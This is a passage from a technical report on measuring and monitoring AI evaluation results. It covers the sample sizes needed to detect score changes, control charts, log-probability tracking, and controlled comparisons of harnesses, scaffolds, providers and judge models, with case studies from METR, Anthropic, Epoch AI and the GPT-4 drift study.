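Much of that variance comes from the choice of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a result into two parts: the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others, and the average variance within a task, because a model may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the 0.25 consists of 0.15 between tasks and 0.10 within them. If the evaluator runs the same tasks equally often in both periods, a hard task lowers both averages by the same amount and cancels from the difference.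 Only the 0.10 remains:

n = 2 × 0.10 × 7.849 / 0.03² ≈ 1,740 runs in each period

The same formulas give the cost of detecting other changes:

| Change in pass rate | Runs per period, new tasks each time | Runs per period, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 630 |
| 10 points | 390 | 160 |

The smaller figures apply only to whether the score on these particular tasks has changed, which is the right question for detecting a change in the harness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that most evaluations are meant to measure a broader ability and so must also allow for the choice of questions. To estimate how much a harness change would affect other tasks, the evaluator needs Miller's full formula, which adds a term for how much the effect varies between tasks.

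Data from coding agents suggest that 0.10 is a realistic, if slightly low, value for within-task variance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The score from a single run of all 500 tasks had a standard deviation above 1.5 points, even at temperature zero, which implies a within-task variance of at least 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the first paper's power analysis called for about 9 runs of the 500 tasks to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. These come to 4,500 and 18,000 attempts, slightly more than in the last column of the table.

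METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and each model usually attempts each task eight times, for a total of 1,840 runs. If the within-task variance were also about 0.10, 1,840 runs of a reference model in each period would be just enough to detect a change of 3 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a *resolution ratio*, the size of a test divided by the size needed to detect a given gap. Counted in runs, the ratio would be 1,840/1,740, or 1.06, for METR's suite and 0.29 for a single pass through 500 tasks.

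A long baseline reduces the number of runs a new check needs. If past runs have established the old score very precisely, only the new period adds noise, so the factor of 2 disappears and the check takes about 870 runs.

Variation between days has the opposite effect. Suppose the provider's servers make the true pass rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point. A comparison of one day in March with one day in September then has a standard error of at least 1.41 points, even with unlimited runs. Detecting a 3-point change with 80% power requires a standard error of 3/2.80, or 1.07 points, so one day in each period is not enough. The evaluator can reach that standard error with about 2,320 runs per period, spread over seven days.

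Failing to detect a change does not establish that there was none. To rule out a change of 3 points, the evaluator can fix that margin in advance and require a 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −3 and +3. If nothing has changed, this succeeds 80% of the time with

n = 2 × 0.10 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,900 runs in each period

### Tasks that are always or never solved

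A task's within-task variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the reference model solves it. The variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. A small change in how well the harness suits the model changes p in proportion to p(1 − p), so p hardly moves on tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails.

Suppose the model solves 30% of the tasks every time, fails 30% every time, and solves the other 40% half the time. The pass rate is 50%, and the average within-task variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, as in the calculation above. If the pass rate falls by 3 points, the whole fall comes from the middle group, whose own pass rate falls by 7.5 points. An evaluator who ran only those tasks would need 2 × 0.25 × 7.849 / 0.075² ≈ 700 runs in each period instead of 1,740, because the other 1,040 runs are on tasks whose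 results don't change.

Test designers can use this by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Bulut simulated tests on SWE-bench Verified, choosing each new task so that its difficulty best matched the current estimate of an agent's ability. With 25 tasks chosen this way, the estimated pass rate on all 500 was off by 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 for the raw pass rate on 25 random tasks.

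The extreme tasks are still useful for detecting breakage. If a reference model has solved a task 50 times out of 50 and then fails it five times in a row, a library or tool has probably broken. If it starts solving a task it had never solved, the answer may have leaked or the scorer may have become too lenient. A few such tasks are worth keeping, but the evaluator should check them one by one, because averaging would make a change in one of them harder to see.

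Failures on easy tasks can also distort a headline number. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon with its few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes counted as successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. A harness fault that makes a strong model fail a few easy tasks could therefore raise its reported time horizon. An evaluator who tracks such a measure should also chart the raw pass rate.

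### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If an evaluator runs such a test every week for a year and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing five reference models on four benchmarks takes 20 tests, which under the same assumption give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a single week. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing results by question. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests would use a level of 0.25%.

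*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make a nominal 5% test give false alarms 24 to 43% of the time. The paper also describes two checks on the procedure. One compares two samples from the same model, which should show no change, and the other makes a known change, which the test should detect. An evaluator could do both before relying on a reference run, for instance using a halved step limit as the known change.

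Repeating an ordinary test after every new observation is common in monitoring, but Li found that it raised a false alarm 75% of the time on streams with no change. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money and, at each rescored answer, bets that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair at best, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units to 1%. The evaluator can therefore look after every observation without raising the false-alarm rate. Li ran ten such bets side by side, which capped the total false-alarm rate at 10%. The observed rate was about 3%, and the method detected 97% of the real changes in the main dataset. This caution slows detection, and for a subtle update of the judge the typical delay was about 500 items, of which roughly 100 were rescored answers.

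### A control chart for a pass rate

A control chart handles repeated testing by setting wider limits. With limits at three standard deviations, a steady process gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, or once in seven years of weekly runs. An evaluator with 20 such charts would still get a false alarm about every 18 weeks. *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (Muritala, Brown and colleagues, 2026) presents a chart for pass-or-fail data, designed to average 370 or 500 samples between false alarms. In simulations, the chart detected moderate shifts within three to seven samples.

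Suppose an evaluator runs a reference model ten times on each of the same 100 tasks every week, and its long-run pass rate is 50%. With a within-task variance of 0.10, the weekly score has a standard deviation of √(0.10/1,000), or 1 percentage point. The Shewhart limits for single scores are 47% and 53%, and the settled limits for an EWMA with a weight of 0.2 are 49% and 51%.

The simulation below takes its chance errors from the same eight random numbers used earlier for the scatter in the faulty balance. In one version, the true pass rate falls by 0.3 points every week from week 1. In the other, it drops by 4 points in week 5 and stays there.

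| Week | Chance error | Slow decline: score | EWMA | Sudden drop: score | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 50.5 | 50.10 | 50.8 | 50.16 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 48.6 | 49.80 | 49.2 | 49.97 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 48.7 | 49.58 | 49.6 | 49.89 |
| 4 | +1.0 | 49.8 | 49.62 | 51.0 | 50.12 |
| 5 | +0.2 | 48.7 | 49.44 | 46.2 | 49.33 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 48.1 | 49.17 | 45.9 | 48.65 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 48.92 | 46.0 | 48.12 |
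| 8 | +1.3 | 48.9 | 48.91 | 47.3 | 47.95 |

The EWMA signals the slow decline in week 7, when the true pass rate has fallen by 2.1 points. During that decline, no single score crosses the Shewhart limit in the eight weeks. The Shewhart chart detects the sudden drop immediately, in week 5, and the EWMA detects it a week later. Both charts use the same scores, so running them together requires no extra measurements.

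The choice of limits matters as much as the choice of chart. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) lists the *P chart* as a standard chart for proportions, such as the share of defective items in a batch. Its usual formula assumes that every item is a fresh draw, which here gives a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 points, and limits of about 45.3 and 54.7. The lowest score after the sudden 4-point drop is 45.9, so a P chart would have missed the drop in all four weeks. When the tasks stay the same, the evaluator should calculate the limits from the within-task variance or, better, from the scatter of a dozen or more baseline weeks, which also includes any variation between days.

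### Signals that move before the pass rate

A pass-or-fail result omits most of what happened in a run. A change in the setup may make the model write longer answers or retry more commands, yet alter the result on very few tasks. Measures that respond directly to the change, such as answer length or retry count, can reveal it with far fewer runs.

The length of a run can be measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose the length of runs on the same task has a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, and a new chat template makes runs 5% longer. Detecting this increase takes 2 × 7.849 × (30/5)² ≈ 565 runs in each period. If the template also lowers the pass rate by 1 percentage point, detecting that drop takes 15,700 runs in each period.

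Error rates have a different advantage: they start close to zero, where there is little scatter. Suppose the share of runs that end in a server error or timeout rises from 0.5% to 2%. With the variance p(1 − p) for each period, the evaluator needs roughly

n = 7.849 × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.015² ≈ 860 runs in each period

If half of the additional failed runs would otherwise have succeeded, the pass rate falls by only 0.75 points, and detecting that fall takes about 27,900 runs.

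Output probabilities are even more sensitive. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" and record these logarithms for the first token of the reply. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over ten replies from each of the two periods they are comparing. They then shuffle the replies between the periods many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

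They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models and compared it with a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. Overall, the two were about equally good at telling altered models from unaltered ones, but log probabilities were much better with small alterations. The benchmark reliably detected deleted weights only when at least 1/16 of them were gone, while log probabilities did so at 1/1,024. Hourly checks for a year would cost $332 with the benchmark and about $0.14 with log probabilities. At the lower price, an evaluator can afford to check far more often than the daily trackers that rerun whole benchmarks.

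Miller suggests a related use of these probabilities within the evaluation. When a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, the evaluator can record the probability of the correct letter instead of sampling an answer. This eliminates the within-task variance but does not work for agents or for models that reason before answering. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between tasks.

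Only 23% of the working endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tried on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the more common case, in which the user sees only the text, and also relies on the first token of each reply. Neither method shows whether a detected change will affect scores. A provider's switch to different graphics processors may shift every log probability slightly without changing the pass rate. The evaluator can treat a detected change as a reason to make a full reference run.

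Log probabilities can reveal changes only in the weights and serving stack. For the scaffold, an evaluator can chart the number of steps per run and the share of tool calls that fail. For the scorer, the evaluator can chart the share of answers in which it finds no result to mark.

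## Controlled comparisons of evaluation harnesses

In January 2026 METR replaced the software it had used to test AI models since 2023. The change was planned and the old software still worked, so METR could compare the same models on the same tasks in both.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

The old software, Vivaria, was METR's own. Its replacement, Inspect, is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR reports its results as time horizons. To calculate one, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, mostly by paying people to do it against the clock. It then fits the model's successes and failures with a curve of the form

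p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p = 1/2. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the old suite of 170 tasks. The figures are in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

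| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

If METR had kept only one reference model, its conclusion would have depended on which one. With only GPT-4o, METR would have estimated that Inspect shortens time horizons by about a third. To keep the series comparable, it would have multiplied later results by 9.2/6.0, which would have turned Opus 4.5's 270 minutes under Inspect into 414, although Vivaria gave 289. With only Sonnet 4.5, METR would have corrected in the opposite direction and turned the 270 minutes into 201. With only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have found almost no change. Across all five models, time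 horizons fell by an average of 6%, but if the five were a random sample of models, the 95% interval for that average would run from a 33% fall to a 31% rise.

The intervals in the table overlap almost completely, but they are too wide for comparing the harnesses because they allow for the choice of tasks, and the tasks were the same in both columns. METR therefore compared each model's success rates task by task with a paired t-test. Only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly, and both did better in Vivaria. If the harness made no difference, two or more of five independent tests would be significant at the 5% level only about 2% of the time, so the harness probably had a real effect. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon changed almost as much as GPT-4o's without a significant difference in success rates, probably because a few results on long tasks can move the point where the curve crosses 50%.

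METR takes the two significant results as evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. All five models run behind their developers' APIs, and the two whose scores fell significantly are both OpenAI's, so a change in OpenAI's serving stack between the Vivaria and Inspect runs could also explain these results. For four of the five models, the Vivaria figures equal METR's earlier published estimates, so they probably come from stored runs. METR first published a result for o3 in April 2025, nine months before the comparison. Fresh Vivaria runs, alternated with the Inspect runs over the same few days, would have distinguished the two explanations.

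METR was also changing its tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, for a new total of 228, and ran three models on the new suite in both harnesses:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

o3's estimate rose by 25 minutes from the first column to the last. The harness would seem to have lowered o3's estimate by 16 minutes if METR had switched it before changing the tasks, but to have raised it by 3 minutes if METR had switched it afterwards. The fall on the old tasks either was partly chance or arose in tasks that METR then removed or rewrote, often because their instructions were confusing or their scoring was faulty. METR attributes only a small share of the overall change in its estimates to the harness,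 and the last two columns support that for these three models.

Of the 33 models with earlier estimates, METR re-estimated only 14. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR ran the new tasks in Vivaria on two models that were about to be withdrawn. Its trend since 2019 therefore combines early results from the old setup with later ones from the new, and nobody can now rerun the withdrawn models to check whether the two sets of results are comparable.

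### A mistake that both harnesses shared

The comparison could not have revealed the penalty term in METR's analysis code that made its curves too shallow. The penalty was proportional to β², so it pulled β towards zero.

For example, suppose a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. The 50% point then depends on extending the curve. With β = 1, the curve reaches 50% at 2 × 4 = 8 hours. With β = 0.8, it reaches 50% at 2 × 4^(1/0.8), or 11.3 hours. The time horizon is 41% longer, although the model's success rate on two-hour tasks is the same.

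On 3 March 2026 METR gave the data 10,000 times more weight relative to the penalty, which made the penalty negligible. Some recent models' time horizons fell by 20%, while older models' changed by less. METR had calculated both columns of its January comparison with the penalty in place, so the results agreed about as well as they would have without it. For the same reason, regular reruns of a reference model would not have revealed the mistake. Withdrawn models cannot be rerun on a new harness, but METR could correct this error for them too by refitting their stored results.

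Other defensible choices in the analysis have effects as large as any in the harness comparison. When METR fitted several alternative curves to the same attempts, some reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. The problem grows as models become too capable for the tasks, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

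### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

While setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic found that its scores did not match the public leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) traces the discrepancy to how its system enforced memory and processing limits.

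The benchmark recommends an amount of each resource for every task. The software that runs a container takes two settings, an amount to reserve and a limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It gives the most detail on three of them:

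| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between strict enforcement and the threefold limit, 3.7% of runs stopped crashing, but the score hardly rose because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Above the threefold limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that could explain less than half of the gain. The tasks had also become easier, because more memory let the model install large packages and run test suites that it could not have run before.

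How much a looser memory limit helps depends on how a model approaches the task. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they write any code. Others program the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A reference model that took the second approach would show no change on this task if someone halved the memory. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models, though the size varied. It has not tested other companies' models rigorously.

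Moving from strict enforcement to the threefold limit clearly changed the rate of infrastructure errors (p < 0.001), but the change in score was indistinguishable from chance. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a reserved amount and a ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two are "within noise of each other". With too few runs, almost any pair of limits would meet that criterion. A stricter test would rule out a difference of more than, say, 1 point, and Anthropic notes that the top places on leaderboards are often only a few points apart.

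On SWE-bench the effect was smaller. Anthropic gave the model up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. If the within-task variance was about 0.10, as in the earlier calculations, the standard error of that difference is √(2 × 0.10/2,270), or 0.94 points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The score rose with each increase in memory, which makes a small real effect more likely, but this experiment alone does not establish one.

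### Changing the scaffold

The largest published differences come from switching scaffolds. Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. Brand and Denain (2025) collected some wider gaps in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the problems in Epoch AI's setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Different teams produced the two results, so other parts of the setup probably differed too. Brand and Denain also found that some models often could not call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold, and those runs counted as failures.

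Studies in which one team runs every combination of model and scaffold tend to find smaller effects, with exceptions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance, those between models 2.7% and those between scaffolds 0.3%. But one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in a scaffold called Pi than in the other two. An evaluator who had used only the other two models as references would probably have concluded that Pi did not lower scores.

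The scaffolds had a clearer effect on token use, though again not for every model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds, so an evaluator who charts token counts only for a model like this could miss a change of scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that pass rates for the same model were within 8 points of each other across scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

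A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing the total score, as Hardy and colleagues found on several benchmarks. Comparing results task by task would reveal this.

METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds put models at a disadvantage. For Opus 4.5, it compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions, rate them and carry out only the best. Neither difference in time horizon was significant. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

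During this work METR read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the usual scaffold. The scorer had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. So a scorer can work well for years and then fail when another part of the harness changes the form of the answers. METR looked for technical faults only where the new scaffolds had done badly, so faults that raised their scores could have gone uncorrected.

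In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each new model on a small development set of tasks, to find out what the model can do. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* instead runs every model in one scaffold to make the comparison fair. Either policy is compatible with reference runs, as long as the reference model keeps its original scaffold. If the evaluator later switches the reference model to a better scaffold, its score will rise, and the change will look like drift.

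Evaluators also upgrade scaffolds during routine maintenance. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports its results on that benchmark, includes a log of such changes. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits together. It then re-evaluated key models, and their scores rose significantly. The reruns measured only the combined effect of the three changes. By default, the page's graph now omits results from before the upgrade, which prevents misleading comparisons but shortens the record.

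Over the next four weeks, Epoch AI made three smaller updates, including a new version of Inspect, and said each time that it did not expect existing scores to change. It was probably right, but a reference run after each update would have tested that expectation.

### The same weights from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, several companies may offer it through their APIs. Epoch AI sent the 198 multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond to several open models through different providers and kept everything else constant. It averaged four runs for each combination of model and provider. Every model's score depended to some extent on the provider.

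Many of the causes were mundane. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, and others returned empty answers or took longer than ten minutes. Users of gpt-oss 120B can choose among three levels of reasoning effort, but Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct setting from the intermediary service OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three. This fault was harder to spot because an evaluator's own log would have recorded the requested level.

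In its experiment, Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after retries as a wrong answer. For the results it publishes, it normally repeats failed requests until none remain, which would remove some of the gap between providers. The experiment therefore shows how much a provider can affect a careless evaluation. Small gaps may also be due to chance. With four runs of 198 questions and a within-task variance of 0.10, two providers' scores would have to differ by about 3 points for the difference to be significant.

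Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that new models often come with bugs that providers fix over time. These bugs are a particular danger for reference runs, because if an evaluator takes its baseline in the week of a model's release, the score may rise over the following months as the provider repairs its software, even though the weights and the harness stay the same.

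Even the format of the API requests can affect scores. The developer MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differ by 23 percentage points between its own format and the common one that OpenAI introduced. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format. Both companies have an interest in promoting their formats, but evaluators can easily check the figures by running the same test with each format.

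Prompts and temperature had less effect in Epoch AI's tests. With gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different combinations of the two, and the differences were not significant. Epoch AI saw variation of about that size without changing anything, so the test was too small to rule out an effect of several points.

### Replacing the model that marks the answers

Developers regularly release new versions of the language models that serve as judges, and an evaluator might expect a newer judge to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with three pairs of successive open-weight judges. Each judge scored the same frozen proposals for machine-learning research. Of these, 48 formed a specially assembled set of reference items, or anchors, and the rest served as an ordinary pool. The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD)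 of the scores:

| Old and new judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the turnover is ordinary scatter, since a judge does not give exactly the same scores twice. Mistral-Small 3.2, in the last row, had a worse problem than leniency. It gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. But it could no longer turn that assessment into a useful score. An evaluator who charted only the average would have seen a shift and might have subtracted it, which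 would have left 93% of the proposals tied. A second chart for the spread of the scores, like the one calibration laboratories keep for short-term scatter, would have revealed the problem.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all scores move together, the evaluator can recalibrate. If the order of the items changes, the evaluator has to rescore everything with one judge, because no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order. If the scores bunch together, the evaluator should not use the new judge. About 200 calls on stored items were enough to tell which case applied.

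However, the stored items have to resemble the real ones. Gemma's new version seemed clearly stricter on the anchors, but the shift was only about a third as large on the pool. Hospital laboratories found the same weakness in their control materials. Mistral's failure also depended on the prompt and the items. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, and the same judge still distinguished good from bad on a set of code-review items, so a check with another prompt or other items could have passed it.

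Evaluators also cannot freeze a judge they reach through an API. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. The study used a single hosting platform, so part of that shift may come from the serving stack. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts the study examined. The researchers lost access to one version of a judge before they had finished, and such a loss would end any series of measurements that relied on that version.

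Newer judges are not reliably better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax's models on four datasets. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next gave a robust improvement. These three studies concern judgements of essays, research proposals and similar work. Coding benchmarks that use software tests avoid this problem, but their scorers have other faults.

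### Variation that remains when every setting is fixed

Every comparison so far has to be judged against the scatter between identical runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing the scaffold moved one model's score on τ-bench by as much as 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. But when the researchers repeated one combination with nothing changed and the temperature set to zero both times, its score went from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

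Much of this scatter begins with rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can affect the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer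 then continues from a different token.

The company, an AI developer, sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the amount of variation also depends on the type and number of graphics processors and on the batch size, and that storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 largely removes the variation. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 vary most. Results from models that give short or confident answers should therefore vary less, which would make those models steadier references.

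One different word can change whether an agent completes a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two runs in which the same model had to add a feature to a component of Django, a web framework. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the model then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Across the study's 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten runs with the same settings over 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

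Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this scatter, and it can lower a score. In the same study, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero.

Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, its improved version took 42 seconds for a workload that the standard software finished in 26. An evaluator with its own hardware can use this method to get a check standard with no scatter. If the model's answer to a stored question changes by even one token, the evaluator knows without a statistical test that something in the serving stack has changed. The evaluator would still need full reference runs to find out whether the change affects scores, and those runs would still vary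 if the agent's commands depend on timing or a network.

### Planned comparisons and routine monitoring

Anthropic could attribute the 6-point difference to resource limits because it had changed nothing else. An evaluator cannot attribute a fall in a reference model's weekly score to a specific cause in this way. A planned comparison can also alternate the old and new setups over the same days, so that any change at the provider affects both equally. If evaluators run these comparisons only occasionally, they can include many models in each one. METR did this and found that its switch had not affected all models alike.

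Someone has to suspect a cause before they can test it with a controlled comparison. Anthropic designed its experiment only after a high error rate and a mismatch with the leaderboard made it suspect the infrastructure, and METR found its scorer's problem with spaces by reading failed runs. People are unlikely to run a full comparison for a minor software update they expect to have no effect. Regular reference runs cover such updates without anyone having to single them out, and show roughly when a change occurred.

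Controlled comparisons could also measure effects where there is no obvious old and new version to compare. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured the effect. Running a reference model at different hours for a few weeks would give an estimate.

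## Monitoring of deployed AI systems and incident reports

Users of a commercial AI service can rarely run an older version alongside the current one, but in the summer of 2023 OpenAI's API offered both the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports large differences between the two versions of each model on the same tasks. GPT-4's drop on prime numbers depended heavily on the choice of questions, and its drop in coding came from a strict scorer, so the results did not prove that GPT-4 had become worse, as many readers concluded.

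### Two versions of GPT-4

These are GPT-4's results on five of the eight tasks:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as submitted | 52% | 10% |
| Giving an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering multi-step questions as an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

For the coding task, Chen and colleagues took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They asked the model for code only and sent each whole reply to the site's automatic judge. The June version put triple quotation marks around its code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly. The judge treated the marks as part of the program and rejected it.

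In their commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the scoring in the paper's first version penalised the model for trying to be helpful, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. A later version of the paper adds that check. With the extra text removed, the June version of GPT-4 solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%, so a fall of 42 points became a rise of 18. On 50 problems, that is a rise from 26 to 35. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 15, so the result is better evidence against a decline than for an improvement.

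Chen and colleagues still regard the new format as a problem, because it can break software that passes GPT-4's replies directly to another program. The 10% figure is the relevant one for a company with such software, while someone who wants to know how well GPT-4 can program should use the 70% figure.

A strict format also explains part of the largest rise in the table. The agent software required each reply to follow a set pattern. In one example, the March version found the right answer but did not follow the pattern, so the software returned an error message.

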